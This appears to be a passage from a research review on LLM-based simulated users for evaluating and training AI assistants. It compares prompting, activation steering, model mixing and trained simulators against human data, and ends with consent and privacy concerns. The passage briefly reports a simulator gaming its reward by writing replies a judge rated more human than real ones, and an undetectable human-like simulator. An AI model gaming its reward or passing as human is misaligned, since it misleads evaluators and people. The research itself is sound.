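Tests on more topical questions have been less encouraging. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote the report for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer, and 12.8 points is the largest error, not the average. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model does best on questions its training data have covered many times.

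More information about the respondents did not reliably help either. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting record and one of their attitudes to the prompt. Accuracy sometimes fell, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Because the added details were about people, the result doesn't show how a factual brief about events would affect accuracy.

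Parikh and colleagues come closer to testing access to news. They analysed daily predictions from nine model set-ups during the 2024 US presidential election, each estimating what percentage of voters would view a candidate favourably. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, and the median prediction was 10 to 15 points above the polls. The versions with internet access were not consistently more accurate, even though the polls were online. However, the models had no personas and forecast the whole electorate's answer, and a web search may miss facts that a carefully written brief would contain.

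An older study suggests that news can help a model predict public opinion if the model is trained on enough of it. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to the output of particular news sites, television channels or radio programmes. The models predicted each audience's survey answers about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and did better for people who followed the media closely. That difference supports giving different personas different amounts of news. But the models represented whole audiences and learned from large collections of text, whereas a seeded persona usually gets one story in its prompt.

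### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing *PRISM-X* data could give a rough first answer. Researchers could find the trials in which people opened the conversation with an event from after GPT-4o's training and check whether the simulator predicted those people's preferences less accurately than others'. There may be too few such trials for a firm result, and they wouldn't show the effect of a factual brief.

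A proper test would use the same personas, simulator and assistants throughout and change only the seed:

| Condition | What the simulator receives besides the persona |
|---|---|
| No seed | A general instruction to start a conversation |
| Older subject | A subject that was already familiar before the simulator's training ended |
| Headline | A headline about an event from after the training |
| Headline and brief | The same headline with about 100 words of facts |

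Comparing conversations seeded with older subjects to unseeded ones shows the effect of supplying any subject. Comparing seeds that have only a headline to seeds that add a brief shows whether the simulator needs the facts. The assistants should include one with web search and one without, so that they really differ in how they handle news and the simulated users have a difference to find.

One group of real people would discuss the same headlines and older subjects with the same assistants, and another group would choose their own subjects. The first group's choices would test the simulator's accuracy on a given subject, and the second group's conversations would show how much weight to give each subject. About 200 people per type of subject give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point error in an assistant's share, assuming that nearly everyone gets a different headline and that there are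 enough simulated conversations to make their random error negligible. The team should register the simulated results before collecting the human ones, as Bafna and colleagues did.

The experiment could also vary how much of a real conversation the simulator receives. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) does this with Reddit threads, which simulated users continue after 0, 5, 15 or 25 real comments. In a study of assistants, the simulator could take over after a real person's first, second or third message. If its choices became more accurate with each additional real message, the opening subject would explain only part of the simulator's error.

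If the brief reduced the error on news topics and the headline alone did not, teams would have good reason to pay for written briefs. If older subjects brought the overall result just as close to people's, a team interested only in the overall share could use a fixed list of subjects instead of updating the news.

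## Adjusting simulated users without training

A simulated user can start from the right subject and still talk about it in a way few people would. The nurse from Leeds might type "why has my pension gone down", while a simulator writes two tidy sentences and thanks the assistant in advance. Teams can make simulated users more like people without training a model, by changing the prompt, mixing several models, or altering a model's internal activity as it writes. However, few of the tests of these methods measured whether study results also became more accurate.

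### How far apart people and simulated users are

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read what each user wrote in a conversation and score it from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table gives the averages for people and for GPT-4o after its own conversations.

| Trait | What a high score means | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Informal, terse, with slips of grammar | 7.28 | 2.27 |
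| Sycophancy | Praise and unwarranted agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | Volunteering values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Persona parroting | Repeating the profile word for word | 1.36 | 3.62 |

Ninety per cent of people's conversations got the lowest possible score for sycophancy, compared with 14% of the simulated ones.

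These gaps remained even though GPT-4o was prompted to chat naturally, keep a casual tone and write at most 50 words. A general request to sound human is therefore not enough to close them, at least for this model.

The naturalness score is less dependable than the others. When GPT-5.4 scored the same simulated conversations three times, the agreement between its naturalness scores was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect. For the human conversations, agreement was at least 0.86 on every trait. That much noise can't explain a gap of five points, but it could hide a small difference between two versions of a simulator's prompt.

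### Why manner affects the results

The four assistants in *PRISM-X* gave replies that were 1.25 points more opinionated, 0.85 points more specific and 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, on the same 10-point scale. Some of this difference may come from the different subjects. The judging was less distorted, as simulated users rewarded sycophancy and specificity about as much as people did, though they gave less credit for relationship-seeking.

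Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each message affected the next. They took conversations with at least three user messages, scored every message separately, and fitted a regression of this form:

$$s^{\text{assistant}}_{t} = a\, s^{\text{assistant}}_{t-1} + b\, s^{\text{user}}_{t-1} + \dots$$

Here $s$ is the sycophancy score and $b$ measures how the assistant's reply depends on the user's previous message. With people, $b$ was 0.151, so a more sycophantic message tended to bring a more sycophantic reply. With simulated users, $b$ was −0.084, so the reply to such a message tended to be less sycophantic. For relationship-seeking, $b$ also changed sign, from 0.139 with people to −0.084 with simulated users.

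Simulated users could therefore mislead a team studying whether an assistant grows more flattering during a long conversation. The evidence is limited because the analysis covers only the two fine-tuned assistants and relates successive messages without an experiment. People hardly ever flattered the assistant, so the human figure reflects small rises from the bottom of the scale, whereas simulated users were already flattering it heavily by their second message. An assistant may react differently to a first compliment than to a fourth.

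### Writing the differences into the prompt

The easiest adjustment is to measure how real and simulated messages differ, then prompt the simulator to reduce those differences. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 of their customer-service tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the customer. In the new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

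| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
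| User-Sim Index (higher is better) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| ECE (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The first three features moved closer to human behaviour and the next four moved further away. The simulator expressed uncertainty twice as often as people when told to express it, and showed emotion less often than before when told to show frustration. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with real customers, as the higher ECE shows.

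The trial was small, and Zhou and colleagues don't take it as proof that prompting can't work. It had fifty tasks in five difficulty groups, or about ten per group, so one extra success or failure changes a group's success rate by about 10 percentage points. Chance may therefore account for part of the rise in ECE. The User-Sim Index is also very sensitive to rare behaviours. When emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, the score for that feature dropped from 100 to 70.

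The overshooting probably happened partly because the instructions said which way to change a behaviour but not by how much. A model writing one conversation isn't told that only 6% of all customers' messages should sound unsure. A team could instead give the instruction to a randomly chosen share of the personas and adjust that share until the overall rate is right. The trial didn't test this method, which would control how often a behaviour occurs but not whether it occurs at a believable moment.

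### Revising the prompt automatically

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, automated the cycle of measuring and rewriting. Their simulated users hold conversations with a search system, and the real messages come from TREC iKAT, a public benchmark whose organisers wrote the users' questions. Each round of the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the simulator and save every message, search and result.
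2. Group the ways in which its messages differ from the real ones.
3. Have a second language model, from a different family, propose several edits to the prompt.
4. Score each edit on a calibration set and keep the best one only if it does not lower the score.
5. Track the result on a separate set of conversations.

Over 12 runs, the final style score on held-out conversations averaged 0.76, compared with 0.56 for an unchanged prompt. Without the check in step 4, it averaged 0.63, not clearly better than the unchanged prompt. The average message shrank from 37.5 words under the model's default style to 11.0, close to the average of 12.8 in real messages. But politeness overshot again, appearing in 39% of messages after the revisions, compared with 21% of default messages and 12% of real ones.

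The automatic search was hardly worth running for style, because a single handwritten instruction asking for about 12 words and no pleasantries scored 0.80 on a set of messages where the search procedure scored 0.68.

Zerhoudi and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones. They report its AUC, the chance that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.88 with the default prompt and about 0.85 with the best revised prompt, so the classifier could still easily tell simulated messages from real ones. Showing the simulator real messages as examples brought the message length to 12.3 words, but the AUC was 0.94.

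The better style also did not improve the simulator's ranking of 12 search systems, which stayed the same whichever version wrote the messages. That ranking already agreed with the official one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.66 to 0.91 depending on the year. It came from a separate step in which a language model judged whether the retrieved passages were relevant. When the team let the procedure edit that step's instructions, the procedure found no edit worth keeping.

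The style of the messages affected the estimate of how well a search system works. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched with each version's messages and scored the top five passages from 0 to 1, giving more credit when relevant passages ranked higher. On 116 questions from 2024, searches with the real messages averaged 0.016.

| Source of the search message | Average words | Overestimate of the score |
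|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 28 | 0.136 |
| Default message cut short | 11 | 0.071 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |

If the system needed a score of at least 0.05 to launch, testing it with any of these versions would have led to its approval, even though it was failing nearly all its real users. Only a simulator with trained weights showed no detectable bias. On 41 easier questions from 2023, none of the versions was detectably biased, so the error appeared where real users struggled most.

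Shortening the simulated users' messages left most of the error in place because the simulated users still asked for different things than real users did. The default messages retrieved about 1% of the top five passages that a real message retrieved, and the shorter messages retrieved about 1.5%.

### Mixing different simulators

A single model tends to play every user in much the same way, so a mixture of models may cover more of the variety among real users. Suppose half of real users are curt and half write at length. A simulator that is always curt would imitate this population poorly, as would one that always writes at length, but an even mix of the two would match the real proportions.

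In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 simulators. They extracted users' goals from 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had every simulator pursue those goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. The researchers then grouped embeddings of these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

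If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when every kind of behaviour is equally common in both groups. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals had a divergence of 0.028, which is the practical target.

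The researchers mixed two simulators by randomly choosing one to play each conversation. With the clusters held fixed, the divergence of an even mix can't exceed the average of its two members' divergences. The mix has a lower divergence than the better member only if the two make sufficiently different errors. The table shows four pairs on the coding task.

| Pair | Better one alone | Average of the two | Mixed |
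|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.226 |
| gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.320 | 0.288 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.298 | 0.251 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.362 | 0.346 |

The best mix removed about 9% of the distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the target. On writing, the same pair improved only from 0.466 to 0.459. Mehri and colleagues say the last pair failed because its members are similar, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was also much further from real users to begin with, which would have made the mix worse anyway.

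Mixing models can't supply a behaviour that none of them shows. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, purely businesslike users, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users left out. Most of the other simulators behaved much like one another. A simple classifier using the behaviour descriptions could tell any single simulator from real users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

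Mixing needs no extra conversations, so the main added requirement is access to a second model. In the study with 500 personas, the team would randomly assign one of the two models to each persona and keep it for both assistants, so that A and B talk to the same simulated person. Mehri and colleagues used only one assistant and measured only the users' behaviour, so it is unknown whether mixing makes the comparison between A and B more accurate.

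### Steering the model towards the user's role

The most technical method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Jeong and colleagues applied the method mainly to Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to make it behave less like an assistant when it plays a user.

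They collected 720 real conversations, 30 from each of 24 types. The model reflected on each conversation twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and another model removed reflections that didn't fit the role. The researchers recorded the activations at the start of each reflection and subtracted the assistant's average from the user's. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, most of what relates to its topic cancels out, leaving a direction $v$ that represents the user's role. While the model writes, they push its activations $h$ that way:

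$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ ranged from 0 to 0.3 because stronger steering degraded the output. On single requests, steering at the most responsive layer of the network raised a style score for brevity, informality and gradual disclosure from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5.

The effect was much smaller in whole conversations. Jeong and colleagues had the model play a struggling student in the mathematics conversations from *SimulatorArena*, and a language model rated its similarity to the real student from 1 to 5. The strongest steering raised the average rating from 2.61 to 2.73. Similarity in writing style rose from 2.10 to 2.33, while similarity in how the student worked through the problem stayed at 3.13. The table shows how often the students' messages contained four behaviours.

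| Behaviour | People | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made misunderstandings almost as common as among real students, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and did little about the excess of questions.

Steering also made simulated users give up more readily, but no more often at the right time. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations, each of which ended after eight exchanges, and asked at every step whether the user would leave. With steering, the model predicted a departure in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it picked the correct moment in only 4.4%, the same share as without steering. At full strength, it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first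 exchange.

Steering applies the same direction to every simulated user, so it can blur the differences between them. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, the strongest steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. That makes it a poor choice for a study of personalisation. Without steering, a prompt with a full profile and the real message length reached 3.50, well above the best result from steering alone. However, as in the earlier *SimulatorArena* tests, the profile came from the conversation the simulator was imitating.

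### Testing an adjustment on new people and tasks

Matching a few style statistics is not evidence that a study's results are valid. A prompt can set the message length to 12 words without changing the simulated user's goals or judgments. Checking the same statistics on new data doesn't solve the problem. The automatically revised style from *AUTOSIM*, tuned on conversations from 2023, produced messages averaging 11.8 words, close to the 11.7-word average of real messages from 2024. Yet on the 2024 questions, using default messages cut to about that length overestimated the search score.

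Zhou and colleagues suggest improving a simulator on one set of human conversations and evaluating it with different users and tasks. For the comparison of assistants A and B, a team with 200 real participants could proceed as follows:

1. **Divide the people and the topics before editing any prompt.** One hundred people discuss 20 topics for use in the adjustment, and the other hundred discuss 20 different topics for the final test. If the same people or topics appear in both halves, the prompt may succeed only because it fits them.
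2. **Choose the outcome and the acceptable error.** The team might require A's simulated share to be within 5 points of the human one.
3. **Adjust the simulator on the first half only.** Style statistics are useful here for finding out what to change.
4. **Run the original and the adjusted simulator on the second half.** Both should use the same personas, topics and assistants, with enough repeated runs to make chance differences small.
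5. **Keep the adjustment only if the outcome improves.** A more natural style with a larger error in A's share is a step backwards.

Suppose 42 of the hundred people in the second half prefer A, while the original simulator puts A's share at 60% and the adjusted one at 52%. The 95% interval for the human share runs from about 32% to 52%. The adjusted simulator is closer throughout that range, so the adjustment helped. But its remaining error could be anything from almost zero to 20 points, which doesn't show that it meets the 5-point requirement. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 375 people, and even then the result could show that the simulator meets the requirement only if its share were nearly equal to the one observed in people.

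The second half works as a test only once. A team that tries ten prompts on it and reports the best has used it for adjustment, and needs new people to measure how well the chosen prompt works. If the team will later use the simulator to evaluate new assistants, the test should also include an assistant that was not used in the adjustment, because a simulator tuned to one assistant's replies may not suit another's.

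## Training simulators on human conversations

A team with access to human conversations can train a model on them to write as people do, instead of prompting or steering an assistant model to imitate people. Some trained simulators reproduce task outcomes better than any general model in the same comparison, but others do worse than a prompted GPT-4o.

### Predicting the user's next message

Chat logs usually train assistants: the model reads the conversation so far and learns to predict the assistant's reply. *Flipping the Dialogue* swaps the roles. Its model, UserLM-8b, came out in October 2025 and learns to predict what the person typed next. Training minimises

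$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, z)$$

where $u_t$ is the person's message, $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is the intent, a short summary of what the person wants. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words the person really typed.

GPT-4o generated each intent from the whole conversation. For the nurse from Leeds, the intent might be "find out why a pension payment fell". The intent lets researchers direct the simulator towards a task, but it leaves out some details so that the simulator doesn't just copy it. The simulator also learns to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with three user messages provides four training examples.

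The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers removed near-duplicates, which cut 478,498 English conversations to 384,336, and used 343,951 of those for training. Training took 227 hours on four graphics processors. They started from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, because an assistant version gave worse predictions.

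They measured those predictions by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. On conversations from PRISM, the 2023 dataset behind *PRISM-X*, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model without user training. The table shows some of the behavioural tests.

| Test | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 94% | 74% | 95% |
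| A detector's estimate that a person wrote the message | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (100 is perfect) | – | 1 | 64 |
| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | – | 39% | 94% |
| Keeping to the original request when the assistant suggests another | – | 71% | 95% |

The researchers then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, help simulated users with 65 programming and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6 when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. They present the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no people attempted the tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. Some of the assistant's failures may also have been caused by the simulator, because UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and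 often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function.

### Rewarding messages that could pass as human

Training a simulator to predict one recorded message penalises every other reply, although the same person could have said many different things. HumanLM, a simulator from early 2026, was designed to rely less on exact wording. According to *MIMESIS*, it generates the user's state of mind and is rewarded when that state fits the person's real reply.

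Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a message for being hard to distinguish from the person's own. Their data are chats from 1,288 PRISM participants and discussions among 1,282 Reddit users. They first train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate real messages. The model then writes four candidate replies at each point, and a larger model compares each candidate with the real reply, knowing the person's earlier messages. Its score $s$ runs from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the candidate is). The reward is

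$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

so any score of 5 or more earns the same 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned in early experiments to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

Wang and colleagues then showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked which one the real user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's reply.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
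|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On chat, the Turing reward scored 57% (95% interval 52% to 62%), significantly higher than both alternatives. But a perfect simulator would score 50%, and both alternatives came close to that. People picked the simulator as the real user more often than they picked the actual user, which the cap was supposed to prevent. The simulator may be exaggerating the traits that readers regard as human. The test also covered only one reply at a time and didn't measure any assistant's results, so it can't show whether a study with this simulator would rank assistants more accurately.

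### Learning to write the simulator's prompt

CUE, short for Calibrated User Embeddings, leaves the simulator's weights alone and trains a separate system to write its prompt. *CUEing User Simulators*, from October 2026, used about 170,000 English dialogues, mostly customer service and similar tasks. The method works as follows:

1. Four general simulators write what they would have said at the same points in a real conversation.
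2. A language model compares their messages with the real person's, and the real person's with other people's. It writes commands that describe the differences, in the manner of "give the order number only when asked".
3. An encoder learns to turn a conversation into a list of numbers, and a decoder learns to turn the numbers back into commands.
4. To create a new simulated user, a sampler draws new numbers and the decoder writes the commands. The system adds eight examples from similar real conversations.
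5. Any general model receives the commands and examples in its prompt and plays the user.

The researchers tested CUE against 483 human conversations with a GPT-5.2 customer-service agent, which succeeded in 61% of them. The table compares each base model without a persona to the same model with newly sampled CUE users. The failure columns show how much the kinds of mistakes the agent made differed between simulated and real users, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap).

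| Base model | Success-rate error, no persona | With CUE | Failure mismatch, no persona | With CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 10 points | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points | 0.35 | 0.28 |

CUE brought the mix of failures closer to the human mix with all three models, but improved the success rate with only one. It usually did better than other methods that add a persona, several of which were less accurate than the plain prompt. The simulator received both learned commands and real examples, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. A team could try the examples alone first.

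### Adding users' thoughts and difficult behaviour

MIMESIS, also from October 2026, trains a simulator with both imitation and rewards. Training starts with 21.2 million examples of people's next messages, drawn from 62 collections. It also uses 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a dataset whose participants reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. The simulator learns to write such a thought before each message, and the assistant sees only the message.

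The last stage rewards the simulator on 24 tasks at once. One of them is a set of customer-support conversations in which the simulator has to show one of 13 difficult behaviours found in ThoughtTrace, such as adding requirements late or leaving a clarifying question unanswered. A judge scores how clearly the behaviour appears ($e$), its timing ($p$), its naturalness ($n$) and its consistency with the scenario ($c$):

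$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The reward halves if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it. The larger model did this in 41% of its first attempts. In a third of the conversations, the simulator isn't asked to show any difficult behaviour, so that it doesn't become difficult all the time. The separate score for timing addresses a weakness of prompts that control how often a behaviour occurs but not when.

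MIMESIS-9B, the version with 9 billion parameters, had an outcome calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 on τ-bench, or about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.208 for Claude Opus 5. Two groups of real people differ by 0.081, so the measure can't distinguish MIMESIS-9B from another group of people.

Individual conversations can still go wrong. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then supplied them. GPT-5.5 gave its details straight away, while MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. On *SimulatorArena*, a language model could tell MIMESIS-9B's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

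### Why results on τ-bench conflict

These results seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who tested four specially trained simulators on τ-bench. On their User-Sim Index, which combines behaviour, outcomes and survey answers, UserLM-8B scored 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. The agent succeeded less often with all four trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators following instructions poorly in complex role-play, rather than to their being as difficult as real users.

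*MIMESIS* uses a version of the index without the survey answers. The table recalculates the earlier scores in the same way.

| Simulator | Tested in | Index without survey answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhou and colleagues | 70.7 | 0.096 |
| UserLM-8B | Zhou and colleagues | 60.9 | 0.140 |
| HumanLM-opinion | Zhou and colleagues | 43.9 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.5 | *MIMESIS* | 76.7 | 0.188 |
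| Osim-8B | *MIMESIS* | 80.4 | 0.135 |
| MIMESIS-4B | *MIMESIS* | 78.0 | 0.137 |
| MIMESIS-9B | *MIMESIS* | 80.2 | 0.069 |

The missing survey part doesn't explain the conflict, because GPT-4o still leads UserLM-8B by about 10 points without it. The choice of comparison model explains some of it. GPT-5.5 is a weak baseline on ECE, because GPT-4o had about half its error in the earlier study. MIMESIS-9B's lead over GPT-4o's figure is only 0.027, about as large as the variation that both papers report for such scores. Osim-8B, another trained simulator, also narrowly beats GPT-4o on the index.

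Both papers report that the agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time, but Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent, whereas *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5. If the simulated conversations used a newer agent than the human ones, that would explain part of the gap between each simulator and people. With the three frontier models as users, the agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, 18.8 to 20.8 points above the human figure, and their ECEs run from 0.188 to 0.208. An ECE equal to the overall gap means that the agent did better with the simulator than with people in every difficulty group. Simulators that make every task easier would produce this pattern, but so would a stronger agent. If the agent was stronger, MIMESIS-9B would have matched the human success rate partly by being harder to deal with than people are.

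Differences in training explain more. UserLM-8b learned from conversations in which people pursued their own aims, and it had only a vague intent to guide it, while a τ-bench customer has to pass on order numbers and conditions from a detailed instruction. A simulator that leaves out a quarter of this information will cause failures that no agent could prevent. *CUEing User Simulators* supports this explanation. With UserLM, the agent's success rate differed by 39 points from its rate with human users, and the share of failures that the researchers traced to the user differed by 54 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, which was only prompted to act as a user, these gaps were 21 and 14 points.

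MIMESIS, by contrast, had a training stage that included customer support. Without that stage, its index on τ-bench was 73.9, below GPT-5.5's 76.7, so its lead over general models on this measure depends on the stage. The stage covered difficult behaviour and customer service together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Imitation can also damage the base model's existing abilities. On one role-play test, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7% after training on people's messages, and the model almost stopped reasoning before it answered. A version of MIMESIS-9B that was also trained on users' reported thoughts reached 63.0%. This fits the diagnosis by Zhou and colleagues and suggests that the weakness comes from imitation alone rather than from training in general.

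A fair test would run UserLM-8b, GPT-4o and MIMESIS-9B with the same agent that the human participants used. It should include a service that none of the trained simulators was trained on, such as booking a medical appointment.

### Whether better simulators produce better assistants

Developers also train assistants with simulated users, which gives another way to judge a simulator. If the simulator resembles real users, an assistant that improves by training with it should also improve with real users.

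In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators were built on one 14-billion-parameter model. Three used a role-play prompt, and another was trained on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM-8b. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real requests, and language models mark the assistants' answers against checklists.

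| Simulator used in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with varied personas | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The last column comes from a test in which 283 people worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side, in random positions, for at least five turns. Here too, people preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the one trained with the plain role-play prompt, choosing it 57.3% of the time (interval 53.4% to 61.1%). On WildBench, the WildChat-trained assistant's advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and programming, where an answer's correctness matters more than the conversation.

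A larger simulator helped only if it had been trained on human messages. Increasing the WildChat simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Using newer and larger models with a role-play prompt brought no significant gain.

The same experiment shows how a simulated evaluation can mislead. In tests with the role-playing model, the assistant trained on it scored an average of 88.5 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for the original, but people had no preference between the two. The WildChat simulator exaggerated the improvement less, but the score still rose from 60.9 to 72.9. The error may lie partly in the scoring, since the same language models judged the conversations in both cases, and the simulated users had a wider range of requests than the people did.

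Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason for small simulator errors to matter in long conversations. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the simulator's and real users' reactions at turn $i$, $H$ the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per turn. The assistant's total reward with the simulator then differs from its reward with people by at most

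$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An early error counts more because it changes everything that follows. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the limit is $15\,\delta R_{\max}$ for five turns and $55\,\delta R_{\max}$ for ten. This is a worst case, and in practice errors may cancel or fade. The paper gives the example of a user who praises a bad edit to a document, which teaches the assistant to make more bad edits. In its experiments, a simulator trained on human conversations produced better assistants than a prompted simulator did.

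Training with MIMESIS had a similar effect on agents. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the simulated user, then tested it with nine other simulators in eight environments. The average score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS-9B. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine simulators. No real people took part, and all nine simulators could share a fault that people don't have. The human study by Suh and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that a better simulator helps, though it covers only writing and one small assistant.

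### Whose conversations, and how many

A simulator learns the habits of the people whose conversations it is trained on. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 on new WildChat users but 7.4 on PRISM participants, so it was worse at predicting people from another source. Logs from a company's own customers are the natural choice for studying those customers, but they contain little data on people who tried the assistant once and left, and none on people who never used it.

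UserLM-8b also can't simulate a specific persona, such as the nurse from Leeds. It simulates WildChat users in general, and its only input besides the conversation is an intent. A study with 500 personas needs a simulator that accepts a description or a history, such as the one trained with Turing rewards.

The amount of data needed depends on the starting point. Training a base model to play the user took about 344,000 conversations for UserLM-8b and far more for MIMESIS, whose first stage ran for almost five days on 32 processors. Training MIMESIS on its 2,155 conversations with reported thoughts took only 45 minutes on eight processors. A team with a few thousand logged conversations can therefore adapt a simulator that others have released, as *Flipping the Dialogue* suggests for modelling specific groups. Only a test with people can show whether a few thousand are enough for a particular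 study.

### Consent and privacy

Customers who let a company store their chats for support have not necessarily agreed to let it train a model to imitate them. The safest data comes from people who knew this purpose when they took part, as in a paid study. For existing logs, the team should check what users agreed to, honour deletion requests, and remove names, addresses and account numbers before training.

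Removing names from the logs isn't always enough to protect privacy, because a language model can memorise unusual passages and a story can identify its author. Before sharing the model or its output, the team can search simulated messages for long runs of words copied from the logs. Methods that give the simulator a person's earlier messages need particular care, because the prompt contains those messages whenever the simulator runs. Suh and colleagues limited their human study to writing tasks partly because open-ended requests, such as rewriting a personal email, would have exposed private information.

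A realistic simulator can also do harm outside a study. The detector in the *Flipping the Dialogue* tests classified most of UserLM-8b's messages as human-written, and UserLM-8b's base model probably had no safety training. Teams should restrict access to a simulator that imitates their own customers.

### Separate people for training and testing

All of one person's conversations should go into the same set, either training or testing. Otherwise the simulator may do well in testing by recognising that person's phrases and favourite subjects. *Flipping the Dialogue* divided WildChat by user within each country. Removing near-duplicates matters for the same reason, and about a fifth of the original conversations were exact or near copies.

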